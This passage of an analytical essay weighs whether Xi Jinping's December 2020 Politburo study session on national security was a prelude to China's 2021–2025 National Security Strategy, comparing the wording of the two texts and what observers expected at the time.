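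The ninth requirement is more likely to have influenced later documents. In it, Xi asked officials to think in terms of the rule of law and to make better use of science and technology. Both demands appear in one sentence of the 2021 statement, where the second is shortened to 科技赋能, roughly "empowerment through technology". That phrase appears again in the national security part of the 2026 outline. The connection to December 2020 is reasonably clear, although Xi may have been restating a demand that security officials already knew.

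The sixth requirement is weak evidence that the session played a larger role. In it, Xi asked for security in all areas, which left room for AI and anything else that might become dangerous. But the requirement is too broad to single out AI, and the Party had been adding fields to the doctrine without such a clause.

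## Was the session a prelude to the 2021–2025 strategy?

The Politburo reviewed the National Security Strategy (2021–2025) on 18 November 2021, at a meeting that also dealt with military honours and a report from its science advisers. The strategy is unpublished, so outsiders have only its title and the statement Xinhua released after the meeting, which discusses national security at some length but never quotes the document. It is also slightly unclear whether the Politburo approved the strategy. Mai, in *China's Communist Party targets big risks in countdown to congress*, and Blanchette, in China Leadership Monitor, both wrote that the Politburo "passed" it, but the Chinese statement says only that the members deliberated on it (审议).

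The strategy also came late, ten and a half months into the period it covered. The five-year plan for the same years had been in force since March.

The 2021–2025 strategy had one known predecessor, a National Security Strategy Outline that the Politburo adopted on 23 January 2015 and the Party has not published either. Xinhua's *China's leadership warns of national security risks* (2015) reported that the members saw "unprecedented security risks", wanted security work under the Party's absolute leadership, and promised good relations with other major powers. The Diplomat's *China's National Security Strategy* (2015) pointed out that most of the worries in the official summary were domestic. Most of the summary was about the anti-corruption campaign, and it did not specifically mention cyberattacks, terrorism or any other non-traditional threat, although the government had increasingly discussed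 them.

Blanchette calls the 2021 strategy "larger" than the 2015 outline and "a first in PRC history". Both documents are secret, so it is hard to know how much they differ. The outline has no years in its title, so it is also unclear whether it was due for replacement in 2021.

### What observers expected in December 2020

None of the observers quoted in the press after the session predicted a new strategy. They mostly expected security to spread into other areas of policy. Bill Bishop wrote in Sinocism that everything now seemed to be national security, and Bloomberg News made much the same point two weeks later. It cited a new security review, announced by China that month, of foreign investment in energy, farming, infrastructure and internet technology. The consultancy Trivium China told its clients that fear of foreign threats would shape "all policy making, in the coming years". The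 November 2021 statement supports this forecast, as it covers industrial resilience, financial risk, food, minerals and the safety of medicines.

The academics who spoke to the South China Morning Post linked the session to the United States. Alfred Wu, of the National University of Singapore, thought it might be part of preparations for turbulence during the handover from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. He also mentioned the 2022 Party congress and the promises in the five-year plan. Wang Yiwei, of Renmin University in Beijing, expected Biden to deal with China "in a more systematic way" than Trump had. He also saw risks in opening up the service and financial sectors, and in new areas such as digital security.

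Dan Blumenthal, of the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, said in the Washington Examiner's *Xi Jinping tightening security amid 'paranoia' about domestic uprisings* (2020) that the Party's main worry was foreign forces helping hostile Chinese separatists. The article's evidence was thin. Its inference that the leaders were interested in sharing intelligence rested on an anonymous Central Party School researcher's remark to the South China Morning Post, and the readout does not mention intelligence. Still, Xi put political security first, and the 2021 statement has a sentence on infiltration and subversion that closely fits Blumenthal's view. Jim Carafano, of the Heritage Foundation, told the same newspaper to expect "Chinese improvisation and testing", which is nearly the opposite of a planned strategy.

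### The link drawn afterwards

Liu draws the clearest link between the session and the strategy in *Research on the Fundamental Connotations, Historical Logic, and Practical Paths*, an article written after the 2022 Party congress. Liu sorts the leadership's statements on development and security since 2013 into five stages. The December session falls in the fourth because Xi used it to call for a "Great Security Pattern" (大安全格局), and the strategy meeting falls in the fifth because the Politburo introduced the "New Security Pattern" (新安全格局) there. Liu says the new slogan comes from "the same lineage" as the old one.

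The two Chinese slogans differ by only one character, but English readers could easily miss the similarity. Xi's collected speeches translate the first as "a complete security architecture", while Xinhua's *CPC leadership reviews documents on national security strategy* (2021) translates the second as "a new security structure".

Liu was tracing slogans with hindsight, and so does not claim that the session helped prepare the strategy. The history also includes many other steps, such as a Politburo meeting in December 2016 that Liu credits with settling the phrase "coordinating development and security".

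In a November 2021 report, Mai names the 2015 outline as the precedent for the strategy and does not mention the study session. Blanchette also pairs the strategy with the outline.

### The argument for a prelude

The case for calling the session a prelude has four premises:

1. The same leaders held both meetings.
2. Both meetings concerned the years 2021–2025.
3. Only eleven months separated them.
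4. The two published texts share a good deal of wording.

The first three points are true but prove little. The same leaders held many study sessions within a year of the strategy, including the one on intellectual property. The years 2021–2025 match the five-year plan, and official documents on many subjects cover the same period.

The Politburo also held a study session on security in April 2014, nine months before it adopted the 2015 outline. Two strategies that each followed a study session within a year are weak evidence of a habit, and the 2015 outline is better explained by plans that predate the session. When the Central Committee decided to create the National Security Commission in November 2013, Xi said that one of its jobs would be "to formulate and implement a national security strategy". An essay from soon afterwards, which the Center for Strategic Translation published in English,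 urged the leadership to start on a strategy immediately. It proposed eight fields for the strategy to cover and set goals as far ahead as 2050.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the wording. The table compares the ten requirements with the 2021 statement, and its last column shows where similar ideas appear in Xi's 2014 and 2018 speeches or the 2015 statement.

| Requirement, December 2020 | What recurs in November 2021 | What is new | What is dropped | Earlier versions |
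|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Party leadership | "Absolute leadership" | An "efficient, and authoritative" leadership system | The responsibility system for Party committees | 2014, 2015, 2018 |
| 2. A Chinese path | Political security, the people's security and national interests as one whole; defence of territory | Stability in border regions | The ranking of the people's, political and economic security | 2014, 2018 |
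| 3. The people's security | Only the mention in the "one whole" | Nothing | Doing everything for the people and in reliance on them | 2014 |
| 4. Development and security | "Dynamic balance" | "Deep integration" of the two | "Equal weight" | 2014, 2018, without the balance |
| 5. Political security first | The same phrase | Ideological security; infiltration and subversion | Nothing of substance | 2014, 2018, in other words |
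| 6. Security in every field | Traditional and non-traditional security together | A list of priority fields | The coordination mechanism and the "toolbox" | 2014 |
| 7. Preventing risks | Prevention in particular areas, such as finance and workplace accidents | Stopping social conflicts at their source | The general call to predict dangers | 2018 |
| 8. Common security | The same four adjectives for global security | No concessions on core interests | Reform of global security governance | 2014, 2015 |
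| 9. Modernising the system | Rule-of-law thinking; use of technology | Attention to the grassroots | The ability to "shape" security | 2018 |
| 10. Security officials | Almost the whole sentence | Nothing | Party-building among security staff | 2018, in other words |

Some of the matches are too close to be chance. In both texts, political work is to take the lead in forging a corps of security cadres. The only real change is from an "indestructible" corps (坚不可摧) to a "strong" one (坚强). In December, Xi had also called for good interaction between "high-quality development and high-level security", and separately for a "dynamic balance" between development and security. The November statement combines the two phrases, neither of which appears in the published speeches of 2014 and 2018. "Dynamic balance" was a fairly common expression, though, and the Politburo used it for supply and demand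 at its economic meeting on 11 December 2020.

The session and the November statement also share a smaller change in wording. In April 2018 Xi told the Commission to treat the people's security, political security and the supremacy of national interests as one whole, according to *Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security* (2021), the official English version of that speech. In December 2020 he put political security before the people's security, and the November statement uses the same order.

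The statement also covers its topics in an order similar to that of Xi's list. It opens with a list of duties that runs from Party leadership through the "one whole", development, and traditional and non-traditional threats to common security, and it ends its discussion of security with global cooperation, then law and technology, then officials. Xi's list follows the same order in both places, while the 2018 speech arranges the same subjects differently. Whoever drafted the November statement probably had the ten requirements at hand, or another text that borrowed from them, possibly the five-year plan of March 2021.

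The largest omission is the third requirement, which is almost entirely missing, but the statement is too short for this to prove a change of policy. Most of the additions are specific dangers, including financial crises, energy shortages, and the technology and AI risks that the statement briefly mentions.

### Older wording and the five-year plan

Much of the other shared language is older than the session, as the table's last column shows. In at least one place, the November drafters used older wording instead of the session's. They called for a "centralised, unified, efficient, and authoritative" leadership system, in Neican's translation. Xi's 2014 speech and the 2015 statement have all four adjectives, but the December text has only the first two.

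The Party was also already working on strategy before December 2020. In 2018 Xi had told the Commission to "refine the strategies and policies". In its October 2020 communiqué, the Central Committee called on officials to "carry out the national security strategy", in Greitens's translation for the US congressional commission. This suggests that the Party already had a strategy, presumably the 2015 outline.

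Xi's published remarks at the session do not mention a coming strategy. That omission is weak evidence against a link on its own, because most of the speech may still be unpublished. But the 2020 Recommendations, which he does cite, are enough to explain why the Politburo took up security that winter, even if no one had the 2021 strategy in mind.

Later official histories also give the session a different role. In April 2025 the Party journal Qiushi published a chronology, which China Daily carries in English, that calls Xi's speech a "comprehensive, systematic, and complete exposition" of the doctrine. Chen Yixin had used nearly the same words in 2024. The chronology's entry for November 2021 is the Central Committee's meeting on Party history, and the strategy does not appear anywhere. The chronology thus presents the session as a high point in its own right, which is hard to reconcile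 with the session being a prelude.

Party writers have strong reasons to call a speech by Xi complete, and they may have left out the strategy because it is secret. A complete statement of the doctrine would also have been very useful to anyone drafting a strategy. The chronology is therefore stronger evidence against calling the session a prelude than against the session having influenced the strategy.

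The session probably influenced how the Politburo presented the strategy in November 2021. There is no direct evidence that it influenced the strategy itself, or that the Politburo held it for that purpose. CSIS describes study sessions as meetings that can signal which issues the leadership considers important, and the December session clearly did that. Stronger claims would require a record of when drafting of the strategy began, or a mention of the drafting in the unpublished part of Xi's speech.

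### A strategy for 2026–2030

The Party does not appear to have announced a successor to the 2021–2025 strategy by early December 2026. If the Politburo had kept to the previous timetable, it would have reviewed one by mid-November.

National Security Education Day, on 15 April 2026, was an obvious occasion to mention a new strategy. Xinhua marked it with a long article on Xi's doctrine, which Guiyang Daily (2026) printed. The article cites the security provisions of the 15th Five-Year Plan and repeats several of the ten requirements, but it does not name a strategy for the new period. It does quote the Central Committee's call, in its guidance for 2026–2030, to protect development with a "new security pattern", so the slogan that the Politburo introduced with the 2021–2025 strategy is still in use.

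The Politburo may have approved a new strategy without announcing it, or may still be working on one. If it announces one, the closest equivalent of the December 2020 session would be the February 2025 study session on public safety and social order, held more than 21 months ago. The April 2026 session on natural disasters is more recent, and in hindsight someone could call that a prelude too.
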